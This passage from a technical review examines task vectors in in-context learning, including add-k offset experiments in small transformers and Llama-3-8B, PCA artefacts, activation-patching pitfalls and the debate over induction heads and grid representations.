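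This argument doesn't apply to add-k. An offset is a single number and the line of task vectors has one dimension, so a new offset could fit on the line between two trained ones. If the activations for k = 5 fell on the line, the model might have estimated k, or it might be mixing two entries from its list of training tasks. An add-k model may therefore lack the separation that distinguishes the two modes in the dice model.

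Yan and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used tasks such as translating a word from English to French, and unnatural variants that altered the input word or the answer. As the number of examples grew, the activations for ordinary tasks approached the correct task vector, while those for the variants stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was a partial exception. They didn't intervene on any of these models, so this evidence is only correlational.

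### A task with no task vectors

The bracket task was designed to make the framework fail. In the other three tasks, the hidden value and the current token are enough to predict what follows. In the bracket task, the model has to keep track of brackets from much earlier in the sequence, and no fixed number of recent tokens is always enough.

A small transformer learned the task almost perfectly, but its activations failed even P0. At positions where a bracket depends on a much earlier one, the hidden string and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% unexplained, while the complete sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%. The model was therefore keeping the whole history. Averaging over sequences from the same task would mix these histories, and the average wouldn't represent anything the model uses.

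A model can therefore do a task very well without having a task vector for it. Long memory alone doesn't cause this problem, because P0 to P3 still held for Markov chains in which each symbol depends on up to ten earlier ones, given a suitable window of recent tokens. The add-k task should avoid the problem, because the only useful information in its examples is one number, k, which an average has a good chance of capturing.

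### How many training tasks are enough?

An earlier paper, *Learning to grok*, looked for the change from retrieval to estimation in arithmetic itself. Each sequence contained up to 32 example triples x, y, z with z = (ax + by) mod 29, and the hidden pair (a, b) could take 29² = 841 values. The experiment trained models on some of these pairs and tested them on the others. The models had residual streams 512 numbers wide and four attention heads in each layer.

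Six-layer models began to solve unseen tasks when the training set contained about 256 pairs, or 30% of the total. With fewer pairs, they could only match a sequence to a pair they had memorised. As accuracy on unseen tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that another method was replacing this matching.

The models also needed at least two layers. With 256 training tasks, the two-layer model still failed on unseen tasks at the end of training, while the four-layer model solved many of them. The six-layer model learned to solve them and then lost the ability as training continued, apparently because it came to rely on memorisation. Yan and colleagues found the opposite order, with retrieval early in training and estimation later. A test at a single point in training can therefore miss one of the two modes, and the add-k models were trained for only 1,000 iterations.

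The figure of 256 can't serve as a threshold for add-k, because add-k has one hidden number instead of two and doesn't wrap around. The figure also depends on how the models were trained. The researchers chose training tasks in sets of four, gave every task an equal share of each batch, and used the same inputs for all of them. With ordinary random batches, the models learned none of the tasks.

With few examples, the models solved unseen tasks by a method called ratio matching. Suppose the hidden pair is (6, 6) and the prompt contains x = 1, y = 2, z = 18. If the query is x = 3, y = 6, both inputs are three times as large, so the model multiplies 18 by 3 to get 54, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 29. Two-layer models learned little beyond this. Given about ten examples, four-layer models could also add examples together. If the prompt gives 18 for (1, 2) and 24 for (1, 3),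 such a model can answer the query (2, 5), because the inputs of the two examples add up to it. Their answers add up to 42, which leaves a remainder of 13.

Neither method requires the model to work out a or b. A model could also solve add-k without computing k. For the example "5, 9" and the query 2, it could compute 2 − 5 = −3 and then 9 − 3 = 6, which works for any offset. Passing the test at k = 5 would therefore rule out a list but would not prove that the model represents the offset. In Hong and colleagues' models, the steering results count against this shortcut, because they indicate that the second layer's attention carries an offset that the next MLP uses.

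### Encoding and decoding

A task vector is useful only if one part of the model produces it and another part can use it. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) call these steps task encoding and task decoding. When they trained a small transformer on synthetic tasks, it learned to separate the tasks in its activations (encoding) at the same time as it learned a way of answering each one (decoding).

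This makes sense, because neither step reduces the model's errors without the other. Training therefore shapes both steps around the tasks in the data. In the add-k model, the encoder learns to produce vectors for 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the decoder learns to respond to those four, but neither is trained on 5.

Han and colleagues found that the quality of encoding and decoding predicts how well a pretrained model does a task in context. Fine-tuning earlier layers also improved in-context learning more than fine-tuning later ones, which suggests that encoding was often the weaker step. Whether this holds for a two-layer add-k model is unclear.

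*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* treats a task vector as formed if inserting it makes up for missing examples. The add-k steering experiment comes close to that test, but its prompts contained examples of a different offset. Success in this experiment shows that the decoder can use the vector for a trained offset, but not that the encoder could produce a suitable vector for a new one.

The circle models' task vectors were ordered by radius, even for radii not used in training. This is only weak evidence about how the models encode the radius, because the raw points are in that order too. An offset is harder to get from the raw input, because no single token in the prompt reveals it.

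A model might encode a new value correctly but not use it well, which is one reason to ask the question in the title of a 2024 paper, *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* In the add-k model, researchers could test encoding and decoding separately. To test encoding, they would run prompts with k = 5 and check whether the second layer's attention output falls one third of the way from the vector for 4 to the vector for 7. To test decoding, they would insert the vector at that point into an ordinary prompt and check whether the model adds 5. If only the first test succeeds, the model can infer the new value but not add it, and if only the second succeeds, the reverse is true.

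## Could the measured shape come from the method and not the model?

Hong and colleagues got the 99.9% figure for the add-k task vectors by generating sequences, averaging 200 activations for each offset and applying PCA to the averages. They report one trained model for each number of offsets. Any of these choices could add structure the model doesn't have or hide structure it does. The paper includes few checks for such errors, but it describes the set-up in enough detail to estimate how large most of them could be.

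### Averages can hide scatter

PCA's success is partly guaranteed when there are only a few vectors. Leaving one vector out gives a fairer test. Researchers could fit a line to the vectors for offsets 1, 4 and 10, then check whether the vector for 7 falls two thirds of the way along it. The vector for 7 didn't affect the fit, so a close match isn't automatic. With 16 offsets, they could repeat the test 16 times, leaving out a different vector each time.

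Averaging is a bigger problem. If the 16 task vectors are evenly spaced, the 99.9% figure implies that their typical distance from the line is about 15% of the gap between neighbours. But averaging over 200 sequences shrinks random scatter about 14-fold, so the individual activations could typically be two gaps from the line. PCA on those activations would then give the first component about 83% of the variance, instead of the 99.9% it gets from the averages.

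PCA also can't reveal scatter along the line, because that scatter counts towards the first component. If the activations for one offset were spread along the line with a standard deviation of two gaps, their average would be off by only about 0.14 gaps, so the task vectors would still appear in the right order.

The model answers almost every test prompt correctly, so if the second MLP gets the offset only from this activation, the scatter along the line must be small. With offsets 3 apart, scatter of two gaps would mean an error of 6 in the offset, and a model with errors that large couldn't be so accurate. Accuracy doesn't limit scatter in other directions, which the MLP can ignore.

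The cosine similarities compare individual sequences and show clear groups, but only for the model with two offsets. To see how closely the 16-offset model's activations follow the line on single prompts, researchers would need to plot all 3,200 of them instead of the 16 averages.

### Inputs that shift with the offset

The program that generates the sequences can't combine every input with every offset, because x + k needs a token and the tokens stop at 99. If it draws x evenly from the allowed values, x ranges from 0 to 98 for an offset of 1, but only from 0 to 53 for an offset of 46. Between those offsets, the average input falls from 49 to 26.5 and the average answer rises from 50 to 72.5. Task vectors could shift with the offset simply because the inputs and answers in the prompts change with it.

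Hong and colleagues say that all values lie between 0 and 99, but not how they drew x. They also don't discuss this source of error, so the estimates below are calculated from their set-up rather than taken from their results.

Hu and colleagues could use the same inputs, 1 to 100, for every offset from 1 to 30 because Llama has tokens for numbers above 100. They call the shared inputs, which most earlier studies lacked, a key advantage of the add-k task. When they averaged activations, they also used each number from 1 to 100 once as the query, so the average query is the same for every offset. The small model could also have the same input range for every offset, but with 16 offsets that range would have to be 0 to 53.

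| Sampling rule | Average input, smallest to largest offset | Average answer, smallest to largest offset |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, every x that works | 49 to 26.5 | 50 to 72.5 |
| Small model, x from 0 to 53 throughout | 26.5 throughout | 27.5 to 72.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | 50.5 throughout | 51.5 to 80.5 |

Drawing inputs from the same range for every k keeps them from shifting with k, but the answers still shift. In ordinary addition, no sampling rule can keep both averages fixed as k changes, because the average answer minus the average input is always k.

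The method could produce a line even if the model never subtracted one number from another. Suppose the second layer's attention head only copies the answers in the examples, and the embedding of the number n is n·u + c, where u and c are fixed vectors. The task vector for each offset would then be the average answer times u, plus c, so the task vectors would lie exactly on a line, in order and evenly spaced.

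The measurements on individual sequences count against this explanation. If it were right, the groups for offsets 1 and 4 would be only 1.5 apart. For offset 1, a single answer has a standard deviation of about 29, and the average of four answers has a standard deviation of about 14, so the groups would overlap almost completely. Hong and colleagues instead found two clear groups. Steering also counts against the explanation, because a vector that contained only the average size of the answers would give the second MLP very little information about which offset to add.

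The attention output could still carry a small trace of the inputs along with the offset, which would change the spacing of the task vectors but not their order. This trace would be useful to the model if the range of x depends on k. An input of 80 would then rule out every offset above 19, leaving 7 of the 16, which would help the model predict the answer in the first pair, before it has a complete example.

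Researchers can test for a leak by changing the size of the numbers while keeping the offset fixed. The prompts "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," and "75, 79. 73, 77. 71, 75. 72," both have an offset of 4, but every number in the second is 70 higher. If the attention head copied the answers, the activation would move by 70 along the line, whereas all 16 task vectors together cover only 22.5. If the activation hardly moves, changes in the inputs can't explain the line.

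### Arcs and waves from PCA

PCA can also turn a family of vectors into a smooth curve when the vectors have little in common except that neighbours are closer together than distant ones. The simplest example is a staircase in which each step goes in a new direction: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). PCA gives these four vectors the following coordinates.

| Vector | Component 1 (68% of variance) | Component 2 (20%) | Component 3 (12%) |
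|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The first component puts the vectors in order and the second bends them, so in a plot of the two the vectors seem to lie on an arc. The third component is a zigzag. With more steps, the components become smooth waves, each oscillating faster than the one before. A reader could easily mistake these waves for a periodic code.

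Shifting inputs could produce such a staircase in the add-k model. Suppose again that the attention head copies answers, but the number embeddings are all at right angles to each other and so have no order. The answers for offset 1 run from 1 to 99, and those for offset 4 run from 4 to 99. Each larger offset removes a few numbers from the range, and each number has its own direction, so the steps between the averages are exactly at right angles. PCA would then show the offsets in order along a curve, even though the model represents neither the offset nor the size of any number.

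This effect can't explain the line, though. For a staircase with 16 equal steps, the first component explains about 61% of the variance, far below 99.9%.

The curve for 32 offsets is harder to explain by the method alone. A staircase of that length puts about 83% of the variance in the first three components, while Hong and colleagues measured 96.1%. A smoother family of vectors could come closer to their figure, so the bend in the arcs may come from PCA. PCA probably doesn't cause the separation of odd and even offsets, though. In a staircase, a pattern that alternates from one vector to the next appears only in the last component, which would explain about 0.15% of the variance here, but in the trained model the split is visible in the first two components.

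This error is more likely in the circle task. Its task vectors form a single arc, and two components explain 94% to 97% of their variance. Many smooth families would look like this, so the arc by itself isn't evidence of a specially curved code for the radius. Researchers could test whether the model uses the curve by steering along it and straight across it, and comparing the errors in the radius of the next point.

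### A grid that copying can produce

Researchers have argued over this kind of problem in a large model. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbouring word, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words.

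They then averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and applied PCA to the 16 averages. After 1,400 tokens, the averages from a late layer formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. Ten words arranged on a ring produced a ring. When they put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual order of the week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring.

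Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid next words. They also measured Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of all neighbouring words, which is low when neighbours are close together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph, and that this allows it to do the task.

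They considered a simpler explanation, in which the model copies neighbours from earlier in the prompt. If the graph has n words and each of l tokens is an independent random draw, the probability that the current word has already appeared is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a grid of 25 words, this is 98% after 100 tokens. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then faster. Requiring two earlier appearances didn't make the curve fit either, and Park and colleagues took this as evidence against copying. But their formula describes a perfect copier, which goes from no accuracy to full accuracy as soon as it has seen a word often enough. A real copying mechanism may need many repetitions before it gives the copied word a high probability, in which case its accuracy would also rise more slowly.

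*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply on the ICLR blog track, argues that copying is a sufficient explanation. Induction heads can repeat steps from earlier in the walk, and these steps are valid because consecutive words are always neighbours. The reply reproduces the grid in the same model, then sets the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. It selects the heads by how they attend to repeated random tokens, without using the grid task.

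| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Removing the top 32 induction heads gave the most informative result. The grid remained, but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid alone isn't enough for the model to do the task well. Removing previous-token heads was less informative because it damaged the grid and also lowered accuracy, which either explanation would predict.

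The remaining accuracy of 0.40 is hard to interpret. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard, every step of the walk would change colour, and a model that had learned only this would score about 0.40. The model may therefore retain some knowledge of the graph without its strongest induction heads, or weaker induction heads may account for the score.

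The reply also proposes that the grid comes from previous-token heads, which add information about each word to the position after it. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so the average activation for "apple" contains "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. The reply tests whether this is enough to produce a grid by giving each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA shows no pattern in the random vectors but a clear grid after this single step.

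This works because mixing brings neighbours closer together relative to other words. If ten words on a ring start with vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, every pair has a squared distance of 2. After mixing, the squared distance between neighbours falls to 1, and that between words three or more steps apart rises to 3. The first two principal components, which show the ring, then explain about 60% of the variance, up from 22%. Dirichlet energy also falls relative to the distances between the other words, so a low value doesn't distinguish a model that has inferred the graph from one that has only mixed each word with the word before it.

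Individual activations fit this account. The activation at "math" tends to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word is "plane" or "egg". Averaging hid this pattern in the original plots.

The main problem for the reply is timing. It acknowledges that previous-token heads are active from the start but the grid becomes clear only late in the walk. In the original experiment, Park and colleagues averaged over the last 50 tokens at every stage, so each word contributed about three activations whether the walk had lasted 200 steps or 1,400. If mixing with the previous word were the whole explanation, the plots should look much the same at both lengths. They don't, so something else must strengthen the grid as the model reads. The toy model also adds the neighbour's complete vector, whereas a real attention head first passes it through a matrix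 that removes much of its content.

The grid exists, and the blogger jackransome also replicated it in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, but whether the model uses it is disputed. In a preliminary experiment, Park and colleagues found that changing the activations along the principal components affected accuracy. But those components also help distinguish words, so accuracy may have changed only because the current word became harder to identify.

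*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) supports the view that the grid is mostly a by-product. The models' activations matched the graph more closely as the walk grew longer, but the models often failed to use this structure flexibly in other tasks. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence against this view, at least when the prompt shows how to use the graph. In its task, a model reads a walk of 48 to 80 steps over a graph of fruit names, followed by examples of a fixed move, such as two steps to the right. An induction head can't solve this task alone, because copying the next word in the walk gives only a single step. A model may therefore build a map of the graph without using it, then start to use it when the prompt contains suitable examples.

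The add-k experiment gives stronger evidence than the original grid experiment, because copying can't solve most of its prompts and steering changes which offset the model adds. Part of the line's shape could still come from something other than the offset, just as the grid could come from mixing neighbours.

### A control with tasks that have no order

The reply's toy model starts from random vectors to test whether the same picture appears, a kind of control that the add-k experiment lacks. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used randomness similarly to challenge a prize-winning paper on how language models arrange concepts. They could largely reproduce its results with random stand-ins.

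For add-k, researchers could train the same two-layer model on 16 unrelated permutations instead of the 16 offsets. A permutation is a fixed table that pairs each number from 0 to 99 with a different answer from 0 to 99. One table might turn 5 into 62 and 3 into 17. Each sequence would follow one table, which the model would have to identify from the examples. Unlike the offsets, where adding 4 lies between adding 1 and adding 7, the tables have no natural order for the task vectors to follow.

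The tables in the control must be unrelated to each other. If the control only renamed the numbers in the ordinary add-k task, the model would learn the renamed numbers just as well and could place the offsets on a line again.

The new task would be about as hard to memorise as the old one, with 1,600 answers instead of 1,224. It would be slightly more ambiguous. Two random tables agree on about 1 in 100 inputs, so a single example would fit more than one of the 16 tables about 14% of the time. Researchers could avoid this by choosing tables that never agree.

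Permutations also remove the problem of shifting inputs, because every table uses all 100 inputs and all 100 answers. But using them changes two things at once, so if the line disappeared, the cause could be the missing order or the missing shift. A third model, trained on addition that wraps around after 99, would distinguish between these two causes.

| Training task | Average input or answer shifts between tasks | Tasks have a natural order |
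|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 99 | Yes | Yes |
| Addition that wraps around after 99 | No | Yes, around a circle |
| Unrelated permutations | No | No |

If the model treats the permutations as unrelated labels, their task vectors should be roughly equally far apart, and the first component should explain only about 10% of the variance. If wrap-around addition still places the offsets in order along a smooth arc, their order is enough to produce the arc without any shift in the inputs.

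A line for the permutations would be the more surprising result. It would suggest that this architecture and training procedure place any set of tasks on a line, perhaps because one direction is enough to keep 16 labels apart. The 99.9% figure for add-k would then be weak evidence that the model treats the offset as a quantity. This would account for the straightness of the line, but not for the order of the offsets or the success of steering.

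### Directions that normally do nothing

Interventions can also mislead, because replacing only part of an activation may switch on the kind of normally inactive pathway that *Position* warns about.

Imagine a model whose activation has two entries, a and b. In normal runs, a equals the offset and b is always 0. Later layers ignore a and get the offset by another route, but they do respond to b, so the answer is

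query + offset from the other route + 2b

The activation (a, b) is (4, 0) for an offset of 4 and (7, 0) for an offset of 7. Suppose researchers run the model on offset 4 and patch only the diagonal direction, in which a and b rise together, using the value from a run with offset 7. The activation changes from (4, 0) to (5.5, 1.5). Since b is now 1.5, the answer rises by 3, as if the offset had become 7. The model ignores a, which contains the offset, and never uses b in a normal run, yet the experiment seems to show that the diagonal direction carries the offset.

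Researchers can expose the mistake by replacing the complete activation. Changing (4, 0) to (7, 0) leaves b at 0, and the answer doesn't change. Patching the two entries separately also shows that a has no effect on the answer, and that b affects it but doesn't vary with the offset.

Hong and colleagues' steering experiment is fairly safe from this error if they replaced the whole attention output, because a mixture of two task vectors can't contain a direction that is absent from both. In the toy model, every mixture of (1, 0) and (10, 0) has b = 0, so steering would fail, as it should. If they instead added the mixture to the existing activation, the result could lie far outside the normal range, and a dormant pathway would be a more realistic concern.

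The risk is greatest when researchers choose a small set of directions by how much changing them affects the output, since this search can find directions like the diagonal. For both the 16-dimensional subspace in *In-Context Algebra* and the directions that Yan and colleagues selected for new tasks, researchers need to check whether the part that affects the output also varies with the task in normal runs. A direction isn't suspect just because later layers ignore part of it, since training doesn't penalise a model for spreading a number over some directions that affect the output and others that don't.

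### One run or many

Hong and colleagues mention no repeat runs with other seeds for add-k, so the shape could be real in the model they studied and still be absent from one trained with a different seed.

The models with 4, 8 and 16 offsets were trained separately, and the task vectors formed a line in all three, so the results include some repetition. This makes it unlikely that the line is a rare accident, but three runs are too few to show that it is typical. If only half of all runs produced a line, three out of three would still do so one time in eight, while ten out of ten would do so about one time in 1,000. The curve for 32 offsets comes from a single model, so there is even less reason to assume that its odd and even arcs would appear again.

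To compare task vectors from different seeds, researchers need measures that don't depend on each model's coordinates. For each run, they could report the variance explained by the first component, the ratio of the largest gap between neighbouring offsets to the smallest, and the average error after steering. With 1,000 iterations per model, training 20 seeds would take 20,000 iterations for each set of offsets, a tenth of the 200,000 steps used for a single model in *Learning to grok*.

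## Does a large language model represent the constant in the same way?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also represents the offset k in a small part of its activations, but the offsets don't lie on a single line. Hu and colleagues traced the offset to three attention heads and about six directions in each head's output. Along some of these directions, the task vectors rise and fall as k increases, repeating every 2, 5 or 10 offsets, so the model partly represents k by its last digit.

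The prompts contain five examples and a query, with x between 1 and 100 and k between 1 and 30. Llama answers 87% of them correctly. The query alone gives no hint of k, whereas in many word tasks a query such as "Taylor Swift" already suggests the answer "singer".

### Finding the heads that carry the offset

Llama has 1,024 attention heads. For each head h and offset k, Hu and colleagues computed mₕₖ, the head's average output at the last position over 100 prompts with that offset. They then searched for weights cₕ between 0 and 1 such that the vector

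vₖ = Σₕ cₕ mₕₖ

makes the model add k when they insert it into a prompt with no examples, such as "20→". The search minimised the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero.

The search gave 33 heads a weight above 0.2 and the other 991 a weight below 0.01. Hu and colleagues used only 25 of the 30 offsets in the search. On the remaining five, the weighted sum reached 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for ordinary prompts with five examples, so the choice of heads isn't specific to the offsets in the search. But each of those five offsets still had its own averaged vector, so this doesn't test whether the model can use a vector for an offset nobody has measured.

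An unweighted sum of the 33 heads' outputs gave 85%. Selecting 33 heads by Todd, Li and colleagues' method, which ranks heads by their individual effects, gave only 31%.

Many of the 33 heads need not carry k. Some may only indicate that the answer should be a number. To separate these roles, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's output for a particular offset with its average over all offsets, a method called mean ablation. This keeps the information common to all offsets and removes the information about k.

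| Heads that keep their information about k | Accuracy with no examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| All 33 | 85% |
| The 11 in layers 13 and 15 | 83% |
| The strongest three | 79% |
| The strongest two | 61% |
| The strongest one | 21% |
| All except those in layers 13 and 15 | 5% |

Two of the strongest three heads are in layer 15 and one is in layer 13, counting from 0. A single head scores low partly because its output is too small. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the strongest head's output by 6, that head alone reached 85%, and the second reached 83% when multiplied by 5. The third reached 66%, and no other head in these layers got above 19% at any scale. The first two heads therefore each carry almost all the information about k that the model needs.

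These experiments show that the three heads' outputs are enough to make the model add k, but not that the model normally depends on them. Hu and colleagues tested for that dependence by mean-ablating the three heads on ordinary prompts with five examples, and accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they instead ablated three other heads chosen at random from the 33, accuracy stayed at 86% or higher in 19 of the 20 sets they tried.

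The three heads matter much more than the others. But guessing among 30 offsets would give about 3% accuracy, so 43% means a lot of information about k still reaches the answer by other routes. Hu and colleagues write that the three heads carry almost all the task information. That describes the vectors they built better than it describes the model's normal computation.

Another problem is that they inserted the vectors a third of the way through the network, around layer 10 or 11, while the heads normally write their outputs in layers 13 and 15. The layers in between could change the vectors before they take effect. The ablation test avoids this problem because it changes the heads in place.

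### Six directions in each head

A head's output has 128 dimensions. Hu and colleagues applied PCA to each head's 30 task vectors and found that six components explained 97% of the variance. However, six components would explain about 91% even if the 30 vectors formed a staircase, with each step in a new direction. Their intervention is more convincing, because keeping only the six directions in each of the three heads lowered accuracy by just three points, from 79% to 76%.

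They then looked for combinations of the six components that follow a wave as k increases:

cos(360°(k − φ)/T)

Here T is the wave's period and φ is its shift. Six waves fit with low error, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The two waves with a period of 10 have different shifts, so they place the offsets on a circle that closes after ten steps.

For example, the offset 14 has the same position on this circle as 4 and 24. The period-2 wave marks it as even, and the two slow waves give its rough size. The estimate of size only has to separate 14 from offsets at least 10 away, so it can be off by up to 5, compared with 0.5 on an evenly spaced line.

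The period-2 wave makes neighbouring offsets easier to tell apart. On a circle of radius 1, the offsets 4 and 5 are 0.62 apart. Adding a direction with a value of 1 for even offsets and −1 for odd ones increases the distance to about 2.1. The separate odd and even arcs in the small model trained on 32 offsets would have the same effect.

The evidence is stronger for the fast waves than for the slow ones. Thirty offsets cover only 0.6 of a period of 50 and 1.2 of a period of 25, so the slow waves barely repeat and look much the same as a gently bent line. PCA can also produce slow waves as a by-product, but PCA alone would put waves with periods of 2 and 5 far down the list of components, not among the first six. The fit isn't guaranteed either, since six random directions would capture only about a fifth of a given wave's variation on average.

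Hu and colleagues also tested what the directions do. They call the four directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10 the "unit subspace", and the two slow ones the "magnitude subspace". Suppose the offset is 14 and the query is 20, so the answer is 34. If the unit subspace carries the last digit, a vector with only this subspace should produce answers such as 24 or 44, which end in 4. A vector without it should produce answers such as 33 or 37.

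The results for the strongest head match this description. With only the unit subspace, the last digit was usually right even when the full answer was wrong. Without it, the last digit was often wrong, and nearly all the wrong answers had this error. Hu and colleagues report similar results for the second head and slightly weaker ones for the third.

Their test of the parity direction, which has a period of 2, was less successful. Removing it did not substantially increase errors in the answer's parity or in the answer itself. Hu and colleagues suggest that parity is easy to get right because a random guess succeeds half the time, but guessing would also make half the answers wrong, which they would have noticed. More likely, the model doesn't need this direction, because the circle with a period of 10 already determines whether an offset is odd or even.

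### How the model reads each example

To see where the three heads get the offset, Hu and colleagues split each head's output into contributions from individual tokens. With the attention weights fixed, this split is exact:

output = Σₜ αₜ O V zₜ

Here zₜ is the residual stream at token t when the head reads it, αₜ is the attention weight on that token, and V and O are the head's learned matrices. Hu and colleagues kept only the part of each contribution that lies in the head's six directions.

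The contributions were largest at the answers in the examples. In "5→9", for instance, the head gets most of its information from the 9. It attends more to the 9, and the residual stream there also contains more of the relevant signal.

They then compared each signal with the task vectors for all 30 offsets. Each signal best matched the vector for its own example's y − x, even when the examples in a prompt had different offsets. In a prompt with "5→9" and "3→10", the 9 would signal an offset of 4 and the 10 an offset of 7. The model must therefore have computed each difference before these heads read the residual stream. The heads then collect the results at the last position.

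The probe results suggested the same route for the two-layer model. Hu and colleagues' evidence is more direct because it shows what each example contributes. But it is still observational, and it doesn't show which earlier components do the subtraction. The plots for each model also come from one randomly chosen prompt with mixed offsets. A stronger test would be to change the signal at one answer token and check whether the final answer changes accordingly.

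### Do later examples correct earlier ones?

Hu and colleagues argue that the model does better than simply averaging the signals from five examples, which would partly cancel random errors. They suggest that when one example gives a signal that is slightly off, later examples tend to push in the opposite direction, an effect they call self-correction.

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream at each of the five answers points towards the correct task vector. For each offset, they correlated every pair of these five measurements across 100 prompts, which gives ten correlations. They report the sum of the negative correlations and the sum of the positive ones, averaged over all offsets.

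These sums also show how much the total signal varies from prompt to prompt. If the five signals have equal variance and S is the sum of their ten pairwise correlations, the variance of the total is (5 + 2S)/5 times what it would be if the signals were independent.

| Model | Head (layer, number) | Negative sum | Positive sum | Variance compared with independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15, 2 | −2.01 | 0.27 | 30% |
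| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15, 1 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13, 6 | −0.76 | 0.28 | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21, 0 | −1.84 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21, 5 | −0.64 | 0.50 | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21, 2 | −0.37 | 2.62 | 190% |

The effect is large in Llama's two strongest heads, where the correlations sum to −1.74 and −1.90. The lowest possible sum of ten such correlations is −2.5. The effect is also unlikely to be a coincidence of the inputs, because Hu and colleagues chose them at random. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the signal at the first answer can't depend on later examples. If the inputs are independent, the later signals must depend on the earlier examples.

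This response may not be a correction, though. The measurement shows how strong the signal for the correct offset is, but not whether an earlier signal was wrong. The model might write a weaker signal once earlier examples have made the offset clear, which would produce the same negative correlations. The measurement also uses the residual stream before the head's matrices transform it, so it may include information the head doesn't use.

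A better test would put one wrong example among correct ones, with differences of, say, 4, 7, 4, 4 and 4. If the model corrects errors, the signals from the last three examples should point away from the vector for 7 more than they do when all five differences are 4. Hu and colleagues used mixed prompts to see what each example contributes, but they don't report this comparison.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, also found that examples affect one another. Across several tasks and models, a task vector from many examples was close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. The weights depended on context, and informative, unambiguous examples received more attention. These changes in attention improved the task vector more consistently than changes in what the heads read from each example.

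Hu and colleagues measure the signal before attention weights are applied, so self-correction as they measure it would belong to the less consistent kind. Their claim is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, since all the examples in an ordinary add-k prompt are equally clear and there is little reason for attention to favour any of them. In the test with one wrong example, researchers should measure attention too. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, misleading examples may have less influence than expected, and this could happen just because the model attends less to the wrong example.

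### Comparing Llama with the small models

The small model trained on 32 offsets is the closest match to Llama, because its offsets are also 1 apart and cover almost the same range.

| | Small model, 4 to 16 offsets | Small model, 32 offsets | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 layers, 2 heads, roughly 400,000 weights | The same | 32 layers, 1,024 heads, 8 billion weights |
| Training data | Add-k sequences only | Add-k sequences only | General text |
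| Offsets | From 1 up to 46, spaced 3 apart | 1 to 32 | 1 to 30 |
| Accuracy | About 100% | About 90% | 87% |
| Where researchers measured the offset | Second layer's attention, last position | The same | Three heads in layers 13 and 15, last position |
| Variance explained | More than 99.9% by one component | About 96.1% by three | 97% by six, in each head |
| Shape | A line | A small helix with odd and even arcs | Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50 |
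| Interventions | Steering between the smallest and largest offsets | None reported | Inserting vectors, ablating heads, removing directions |

Both Llama and the 32-offset model use several directions, and both separate odd offsets from even ones. The clearest difference is the period of 10, which has been reported only in Llama. But Hong and colleagues don't report fitting waves to the small model's helix, so a weak wave with a period of 5 or 10 could have gone unnoticed. Applying Hu and colleagues' method to the small model would settle this with little effort.

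Researchers can also use Llama to separate the effect of measuring widely spaced offsets from the effect of training on them. They could apply PCA to Llama's vectors for only the offsets 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 28. This wouldn't change the model, whereas training a small model on offsets 3 apart does. If Llama's vectors still need several directions, the straight line in the small models comes at least partly from training.

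Repeating Hong and colleagues' steering experiment in Llama would also be a useful comparison. On an evenly spaced line, the midpoint between the vectors for 1 and 7 is the vector for 4. On a circle with a period of 10, the offsets 1 and 7 are at 36° and 252°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 324°, the position of 9. The slow waves, however, would indicate an offset of about 4. If Llama relies on the code that Hu and colleagues describe, it shouldn't reliably add 4 when given the midpoint vector, but they don't report testing this.

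The same example shows an advantage of using several directions. The midpoint between the vectors for 1 and 7 is only about 0.3 from the centre of the circle, while every offset's own vector is at a distance of 1, so the model could in principle use the midpoint to represent uncertainty between 1 and 7. The small model represents offsets along a single line, so it has no extra direction for this.

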